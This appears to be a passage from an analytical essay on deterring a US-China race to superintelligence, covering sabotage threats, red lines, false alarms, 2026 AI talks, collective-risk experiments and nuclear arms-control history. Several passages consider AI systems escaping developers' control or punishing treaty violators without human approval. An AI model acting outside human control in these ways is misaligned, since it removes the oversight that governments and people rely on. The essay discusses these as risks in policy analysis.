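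The penalty also becomes less credible as it becomes larger. To prevent a country from rebuilding quickly, its rival would have to destroy its chip factories and robots too, which by then make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more convincing but a false alarm far more dangerous. Forethought's main alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. The gain from defecting would then not grow as much, so a smaller threat might be enough.

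The LessWrong essay *ai 2040 is it actually a deal* raises the opposite concern, that a country might use its destructive power even if nobody had broken the deal. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by crippling both economies. Which concern is more realistic depends on whether the two governments care more about their share of the world's computing power or about how well their economies could do without it.

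China would join because it is losing the current race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The deal is less attractive to the United States, which would give up a large lead in exchange for safety. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's creators individually give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They estimate a roughly 48% chance that such an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Given that risk of collapse, the computing power that would build up during the pause is a serious objection to the plan.

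### Punishment by the AI itself

Plan A needs a government willing to punish the other even if doing so badly hurts itself. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes relying on a future superintelligence to punish defectors instead. Companies and countries would publicly agree that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking a shared restraint should lose more than they gained. A system with roughly human values would understand treachery, and the agreement would be hard to keep out of its training data if enough people discussed it beforehand. A defector would have to worry that the superintelligence it built would not reward it, or would even punish it.

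A penalty that grows with the prize can deter defection without near-certain punishment, even when the prize is large. Suppose the AI takes away the whole prize and imposes an equal loss on top of it. If the project costs 20, defection stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds 40% for a prize of 100 and 45% for a prize of 200. The required chance never exceeds 50%, however large the prize becomes. With the fixed loss in the sabotage example, the required chance approaches 100% as the prize grows.

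However, a government that broke the agreement would also train the AI meant to enforce it. If it wanted supremacy, it would try to build a system that obeyed it and ignored any agreement it had broken. Manheim replies that relying on such a system would be foolish, because an AI that does not care about commitments is not trustworthy. But a government might trust an AI that obeys orders more than one that judges its makers. If it were confident of building an obedient system, it would put the chance of punishment close to zero, and the size of the penalty would make no difference. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at the margin and reinforce other agreements without requiring any new machinery.

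## Detection, red lines and the risk of war

A government that wants to deter a rival by threatening sabotage has to see what the rival is building, decide what it will not tolerate and convince the rival that it would attack. If it gets this wrong, it could start a war over a harmless project or let a dangerous one succeed. Critics raised these problems within weeks of MAIM's publication in March 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that most of the dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. In their view, intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so states would be safer doing so under rules both sides understand.

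### Hidden progress

A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a rival could also pull ahead through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost far less to develop than American frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

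Arnold also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign spies understood what had happened. The spies would have to watch at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States alone, some of them spread over many sites. He adds that a government could plant false information to make its projects look less advanced, and that the spying might itself raise tensions, since an agent who monitors a rival's research can also steal it.

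Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most laboratories is so lax that a capable state can find out what goes on inside. They expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and react.

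Data centres are easier to detect than what happens inside them. The size of a data centre limits what its owner can do, but the same chips can serve customers during the day and train a dangerous model at night. Deterrence that relies on lax security is also unlikely to last, because companies that fear sabotage or theft have a strong reason to improve their security. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that a few months of hidden progress could be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

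With bad intelligence, spies can raise a false alarm or miss a real bid for superintelligence. Arnold gives an example of a false alarm, in which American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for such a bid. Even fairly good spies might raise mostly false alarms if real bids are rare. Suppose one large project in ten is a bid for dominance, and spies recognise 80% of the real bids but also mistake 20% of the harmless projects for bids. Only about 31% of their alarms would then be correct.

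False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state gains less by holding back if its rival may attack it anyway. In the earlier sabotage example, the prize is worth 100, the project costs 20 and a successful attack does 50 of further damage. Suppose the rival attacks whenever its spies raise an alarm, and every attack succeeds. If the spies never mistake a harmless project for a bid, they have to recognise 53% of real bids to deter the state from making one. That threshold rises to 60% if they mistake 20% of harmless projects for bids, and to 70% if they mistake half of them.

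### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A state under nuclear attack knows that its enemy has crossed a line, but AI improves in small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack. A developer could therefore reach superintelligence through a series of advances that each looked too minor to fight over, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing.

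*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see the crossing, and both must know where the line is.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, would not be easy either. A model built for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers also cannot predict exactly what their next model can do, and they often find ways to improve a model after training it.

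Suppose AI does its share of research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half of the work, ten times as fast when it does 90% and a hundred times as fast when it does 99%. Most of the acceleration comes near full automation, which is a reason to draw a red line there. But a foreign government would have to tell 90% from 99%, and at 90% its rival's research could already be going ten times as fast.

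Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has brought down the American power grid. Governments could begin with a vague line and clarify it in talks, or use a minor act of sabotage to show that a rival had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that "AGI" would be too vague a line to be useful.

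In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that precision has a drawback. A state that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it, whereas a vague threat may keep it further away. But the analogy with the power grid is weak because everyone would recognise a national blackout as a grave attack, even without an agreed definition, while experts might disagree for months about whether a company had automated its research. Without a definition of automated research, a government that wanted to hold back would not know what to give up.

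Abecassis also finds a circular argument in the original proposal, which expects the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. The threat works only if the state making it can tell when a rival has crossed a red line, which may be impossible without inspectors. That state could instead threaten something else, such as the rival's ordinary data centres, until the rival let inspectors in, but Abecassis points out that states would have good reason to resist this kind of blackmail.

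MIRI would rather draw the line at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can see more easily. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications. An early line gives a rival much more time to respond, but it also requires states to give up useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Hendrycks and Khoja are close to MIRI's position, since they say inspections could help states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins.

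### Whether the threat is believable

Even a clear red line won't deter a rival that doesn't expect an effective attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a criticism he made with Iskander Rehman and Mueller in a March 2025 RAND commentary. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. And a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat of attack might encourage it to hurry.

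The commentary also pointed out, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, that a state which stops its AI project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. If so, a state may as well continue its project. In the sabotage example, removing the further damage of 50 raises the success rate needed for deterrence from 53% to 80%. If the prize is also worth 200 instead of 100, the required rate is 90%.

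Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be that reliable. In exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, they often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides down, but Abecassis had not seen any attack, even with missiles, that stopped AI development. The exercises are a small and informal sample, and the players' assumptions about sabotage determined much of the result. The objection about hundreds of targets may also overstate the attacker's difficulty, since destroying only the few largest data centres might delay a project for months.

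Hendrycks and Khoja say that the critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, so a state has to know who attacked it. Sabotage happens before the rival finishes its project, and the risk of it can deter the rival even if no one identifies the saboteur. They add that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its data centres, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

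That would slow a race but might not produce restraint, since a government that pays for guards, backups and spare generators may still decide that the prize is worth it. Fortifications are also weak evidence of a bid for dominance. After the drone attacks in the Gulf and Russia, a company has reason to protect any large data centre, even one that only runs a bank's website. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends more resilient AI infrastructure as a way to deter conflict.

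### Why a state might fight now

A state that expects its rival to dominate it later may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to leave the other alone once it is stronger.

Suppose two equally strong states share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, starting this year, or 100 in total. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything, and each loses 15 from the war whatever the outcome. Fighting is therefore worth 35 to each, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave 60 to the rising state and 40 to the declining one. But if the rising state will have superintelligence next year, it could then take everything. It can credibly offer only this year's 10, so the declining state does better by fighting.

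In reality the declining state would be unsure of what was coming. Suppose it expects half of all the benefits if neither side becomes dominant, and only this year's 10 if its rival does. It then prefers war if it thinks domination is more than 38% likely. The table shows how this threshold changes when AI makes the future more valuable, and when war is more destructive:

| Benefits in each later year | Chance of domination above which the state fights, if war costs it 15 | The same, if war costs it 60 |
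|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 38% | It never fights |
| 20 | 18% | 71% |
| 40 | 9% | 34% |

As the future becomes more valuable, the declining state has more to lose by waiting, so a smaller suspicion is enough to make it attack. The example somewhat exaggerates the temptation to attack by assuming a war would settle the matter for good.

The rising value of AI therefore has two opposite effects on deterrence. It gives the leading state more reason to believe that its rival would attack, which makes the rival's threat more convincing. But it also gives the rival more reason to attack without waiting to see whether the threat works.

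Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly if they were about to lose the race decisively. The state ahead in the race might also attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. Arnold describes how each side's fear could feed the other's. Each government would expect to be attacked if its rival believed it was close to superintelligence, so each would want to attack first.

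This temptation may be weaker than it looks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that it depends on the gap between the two states. If China always stayed nearly level with the United States, reaching superintelligence a week late would not disempower it. In the example with benefits of 10 a year, the declining state would prefer peace if it expected to keep at least 28% of the later benefits. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then use the technology better than they do. In that case, it would want to steal American research rather than destroy it.

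Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one country complete control. He saw no sign that either Washington or Beijing thought a point of no return was approaching. That is reassuring for now, but only as long as both governments continue to believe that progress will be gradual. A sudden jump in a rival's capabilities could quickly change their minds.

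Sarah Kreps, whose essay opens the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a faster and more open race to AGI might be more stable, because states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on openness. A faster race in secret would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also give each side less time to check a false alarm.

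Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They see this as a reason for MAIM, which gives such a country less extreme options. They are right that abandoning the theory would not remove the motive for war. But they also argue that a bid for superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that international norms should become more accepting of sabotage. If governments adopted those norms, they would find it easier to justify an attack, whether or not the intelligence behind it was correct.

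Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. This promise has its own commitment problem, because a state that expected to lose its independence next year would have little to gain by keeping it. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, and would combine them with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a society that can withstand attacks. An attack on a resilient AI industry is less likely to work, which makes a first strike less tempting but also makes the threat of sabotage a weaker check on a state that is racing. Mueller notes that a state cannot both maximize its protection and reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable to them.

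### Sabotage between nuclear powers

Wildeford and Delaney think a threat of sabotage may itself be easy to deter. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, and an American government that expected this could ignore their threats.

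This is awkward for Hendrycks and Khoja, who use the American warning about cyberattacks to show that a vague red line can deter. If the warning protects the power grid, it could also protect large data centres. A Chinese government that took it seriously would then hesitate to launch cyberattacks on those data centres, which are one of the main threats MAIM relies on.

They reply that states would escalate gradually and that nuclear deterrence has also worked under imperfect conditions. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China, could not respond with nuclear weapons. The comparison shows that a great power will use force to keep a weaker state from getting a dangerous technology, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same power would risk against an equal.

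The most likely targets of MAIM are therefore also the best able to hit back. Mueller thinks some attacks must be too small or too ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, though nobody can be sure beforehand where that threshold lies. Covert attacks could stay below it, so the quiet mutual sabotage in the exercises Abecassis describes could still happen.

In another chapter of the collection, the political scientist James Fearon questions whether superintelligence would make its owner so dominant. He argues that AI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same moment, despite decoys, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could test. A perfect missile defence would be no easier, because the enemy could smuggle small bombs across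 the border instead. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A nuclear-armed China would be far harder to subdue, however advanced American AI became.

If Fearon is right, there is less reason to race for superintelligence or to attack a rival that does. MAIM would then be less necessary, though Fearon still expects AI to help terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. If they are right, rivals would have a very strong motive for sabotage, but the stakes would also be high enough for both sides to consider desperate measures. The outcome of a crisis would depend on which of these views the leaders hold. As Mueller points out, a government can start a war because it wrongly believes that its rival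 is about to become invincible.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Inspections could reduce both missed bids and false alarms. With agreed thresholds, each government would know what to avoid, and with a direct line, it could explain a suspicious event before its rival responded. Inspections are the hardest of the three to arrange. In their chapter of the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI are often identical and run on the same equipment, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. That would help with weapons but less with a company's general-purpose research, which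 might produce superintelligence without being labelled as military.

By late 2026, the United States and China had made some progress on communication. Their leaders' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

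In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement contains no commitment to slow AI development. Exchanging test methods could help the two governments agree on what a dangerous capability looks like, but it would not show either government what the other's unreleased models can do.

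The incident channel was still vague shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A working channel could be valuable if an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked foreign computers, since the victim might otherwise blame the developers' government. It would be less useful for deterring a secret bid for dominance, because the government making the bid would not want to report it.

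A red line at superintelligence would mean little if one side used the word for AI in general, and the two governments use different names for what they are discussing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a Chinese one about an "AI" dialogue, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI. Trump and President Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

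BigGo Finance also reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the same meeting Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and any guardrails would have to be compatible with that position. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

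In the clearest commitment to come out of Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to an interview with Bessent reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries keep to this, it would rule out Forethought's idea of AI systems that punish a violator without waiting for human approval, and give officials a chance to catch a false alarm. It does not provide for inspectors from either country in the other's data centres or an agreed limit on AI research, and neither government has announced an arrangement that does.

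## Shared exposure in experiments and in the nuclear arms race

The United States and China share the danger of an AI system that nobody can control, even without inspectors or an agreed limit. Formal models differ on whether this shared danger alone would make either country hold back. Researchers have tested a simpler version of the question on volunteers, and the nuclear arms race shows what two governments did when each could destroy the other.

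### Groups that lose everything together

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. The target was €120, so a fair share was €20 each. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the treatment.

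| Chance of losing the rest if the fund falls short | What a player keeps if all pay a fair share | What a player can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A greater danger led to more cooperation. None of the groups facing a 10% risk reached the target, and they had no good reason to pay. At 90%, half of the groups still failed, even though paying was worth five times as much as doing nothing. Those groups fell only slightly short, so their members paid nearly the full target and then probably lost the rest of their money anyway. Each player had a reason to pay a little less and hope that someone else would make up the difference.

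Later experiments varied players' starting money and what they could tell each other. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% game but gave some groups unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60. Poorer players contributed more than richer ones, sometimes twice as much. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about how players felt and what they expected improved the results. The messages didn't affect committed free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind.

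Some AI companies have made their cooperation conditional. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Brundage notes that the 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. If one company relaxes its safeguards, the others already have a reason to follow.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

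Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), some players did not know the exact amount. The experiment had 40 groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost a further sum.

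The experiment had four treatments, with ten groups in each. The number of chips needed was either 150 or an unknown number between 100 and 200, with each number equally likely. The loss was either €15 or an unknown sum between €10 and €20. Before contributing, players could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

When the players knew the threshold, at least four groups in five avoided the loss, and doubt about the size of the loss made little difference. When they did not know it, cooperation collapsed, and most groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, which made the loss certain.

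The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have contributed 15 chips each. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6, return 75 cents and prevent a loss of €15, so contributing is worthwhile. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same 15 chips lower the chance of disaster by only 15 percentage points. That reduction is worth €2.25 to the player, which brings the total return to €3, half of what the chips cost. The group would gain €30 from those chips, but the player who buys them gets only a tenth of that.

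In terms of the offset condition, a single defection can raise the chance of disaster from 0 to 100% when the threshold is known. If the threshold is unknown, the same danger is spread over many small steps, none of which seems to matter much. Barrett and Dannenberg describe this change as a coordination game turning back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Their follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often avoided disaster when the range of possible thresholds was narrow, but almost never when it was wide. With the payoffs above, buying a €1 chip is in a player's own interest only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Learning a little more about a danger may therefore change nothing unless it brings the uncertainty below a level like this one.

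AI developers are much closer to the groups that failed, because nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of a system. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*, lists recent estimates of the risk that AI destroys humanity, including 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton and 10% to 25% from Amodei. He argues that such numbers reflect personal confidence and should not be read as odds, because there are no past cases to calculate odds from.

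Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, compare it to a ladder that companies climb in the dark. Each rung makes a company five times richer, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations, quotes the passage in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* and adds that anyone who discounts the future might always be tempted to climb another rung.

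Suppose the top is equally likely to be any of the next 20 rungs, and a climber counts death only as the loss of the money. Each rung is then worth climbing if its risk is below 80%. The risk rises from 5% at the first rung to 50% at the nineteenth and 100% at the twentieth, so the climber stops only before the twentieth. A climber who follows this rule has a 95% chance of dying. Most people value their lives more than the money and would stop sooner, but they would still find the early rungs hard to refuse.

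The results of the laboratory games may be too pessimistic for a race between two states, because each state bears half of the total loss, rather than a tenth as each player did, and can send inspectors. But the games also leave out the power a state could gain over its rival by winning. A player who refused to pay saved a few euros and gained no power over the others, so the games show how people respond to a shared danger only when no rival can use their restraint against them.

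### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The first serious attempt to stop a nuclear arms race came in June 1946, when the race had barely begun. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American report behind Baruch's plan had deliberately avoided the subject of enforcement. Baruch added set penalties for offences such as owning a bomb illegally, and wanted to stop any country from vetoing its own punishment.

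The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, insisted on keeping its veto. It abstained in the vote of 31 December 1946, saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. Both countries continued their bomb programs throughout the talks.

Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the talks. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, because he understood that Truman would not give up the American ones. Stalin's refusal sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, in which he would have built the bomb whatever Truman did, but the reason Gromyko gives sounds like a coordination game in which Stalin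 did not trust Truman to disarm. One participant's memory is not enough to settle which it was.

Rendall emphasises that people did not yet agree on how dangerous the bomb was. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, armies and alliances had come to depend on nuclear weapons. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do.

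### Seventy thousand warheads

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and the American and Soviet arsenals grew for decades. The American arsenal peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s and the Soviet one at more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s, according to the data site Voronoi. The world total peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026).

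The most dangerous moment in this build-up came early, in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For almost two weeks, the two countries were close to war. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

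The crisis changed what the two governments were willing to agree on. In June 1963, they set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Brundage points out that it took the crisis to get one, though the danger of miscalculation had existed for years. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they kept testing underground and building weapons. By Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen's widely used estimates, the Soviet arsenal grew more than tenfold after the crisis, from a little over 3,000 warheads in 1962.

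Arms control in the 1970s slowed some parts of the race. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year limited each country to two missile defence sites. By signing it, the superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable to each other, an idea that Plan A revives for data centres. A second Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, signed in 1979, set limits on launchers and on missiles with several warheads, but the US Senate never ratified it.

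In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. They destroyed nearly 2,700 ground-launched missiles of short and medium range and let each other's inspectors watch. Fear of nuclear war helped persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to negotiate. But the danger had been obvious for a generation, and the deepest cuts followed only once the Cold War was ending. That suggests the easing of the rivalry mattered at least as much as the size of the danger.

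The number of nuclear warheads in the world had fallen to 12,187 by the start of 2026. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. Meanwhile, the number available for use rose by 141 in a year, to 9,745. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* notes that nothing has replaced it.

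### Using the weapons and building them

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but mutual vulnerability did not stop either superpower from building tens of thousands of them. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest a reason for the difference. Everybody can tell whether a state has used a nuclear weapon, and a first strike on a country that can strike back turns a small chance of ruin into a large one. That danger was large enough to offset the gain from using the weapons. One more warhead in an arsenal of 20,000 hardly changes the chance of ruin, so the added danger was too small to offset the gain from building it. Each side also feared that stopping would give the other an advantage.

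However, the peaceful record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the risk of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would have been 92%. At 1% a year, it would still have been 44%. Eight decades of peace are therefore too short a record to distinguish between these two risks, but at 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war within the next 300 years would be 95%.

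Rendall argues that this kind of danger gets locked in because people alive today enjoy most of the benefits of deterrence, if it does prevent wars, and leave much of the risk to later generations, who will be tempted to do the same. He cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. The sociologist Howard Schuman and colleagues found in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

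### Did nuclear weapons end the need to compete?

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the superpowers should have stopped competing for military superiority once their arsenals were secure. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side can win a war, and additional weapons make nobody safer. Jervis thought the superpowers kept competing because their leaders mistakenly treated nuclear weapons like conventional ones, where having more is an advantage.

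Keir Lieber and Daryl Press disagree in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They argue that competing was reasonable because no arsenal is permanently secure. Better sensors and more accurate missiles can make hidden weapons vulnerable again, and no government can be sure how much retaliation it must threaten to deter an enemy. Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), shows that American leaders in the 1970s tried to exploit their technological lead even while negotiating arms limits.

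Fearon, who doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, sides with Jervis. He thinks a threatened state could nearly always find a countermeasure, such as disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks if an AI might hack them. But he accepts that if AGI weakened confidence in existing arsenals, states would build more and different weapons to restore it, and that this would bring its own dangers. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a superintelligence might be able to disable an enemy's command systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even an unjustified fear of this could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

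Jervis's explanation of the build-up implies that leaders who understood the danger better would have built less, while the sceptics' explanation implies that understanding would not have been enough. The historical record fits the sceptics' view better, since both superpowers kept competing for forty years, a long time to persist in a simple mistake. Neither explanation is very reassuring about AI, where, as Tan argues, a developer has no equivalent of a secure second strike.

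### Why great powers fail to act together

The political scientist Nathan Sears called the condition that nuclear weapons created "survival interdependence". As Gunitsky explains the idea, each state's survival now depends on what other states do, whether or not its leaders recognise this. Sears concluded that governments can make such a threat worse by treating it as a matter of national security, because they respond by arming against their rivals.

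*Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)* summarises Sears's dissertation, in which he asked why states so rarely take extraordinary measures to protect humanity as a whole. No world authority can act on humanity's behalf, so the decision lies with the great powers. If they see the danger as a threat to everyone, they can agree on a response, but if they see it as a threat from each other, they fear their rivals more than the technology. Sears thought the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders personally believe.

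Brundage studied the talks on atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The convention is the most hopeful case because the great powers signed it. Brundage notes that the Soviet Union blatantly violated it, but he thinks norms against biological weapons have at least slowed their spread to smaller states. With three cases, one of them unfinished, it is hard to know whether thinking in national terms makes leaders rivals or results from their rivalry.

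Officials may come to see AI in the same national terms. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and predict that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Suppose an official thinks defeat by a rival would be half as bad as extinction, and that holding back would make defeat certain. If racing were sure to bring victory unless it caused extinction, it would be the better choice at any risk of extinction below 50%.

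Sears also asked whether the ability to destroy ourselves grows faster than the political ability to control it. If it does, he suggested, that could be one reason astronomers have found no other civilisations. This is speculation, but the nuclear case fits the pattern to a modest extent. The superpowers could destroy each other by the early 1960s, but they did not abolish any class of missile until 1987.

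### A machine with nothing to lose

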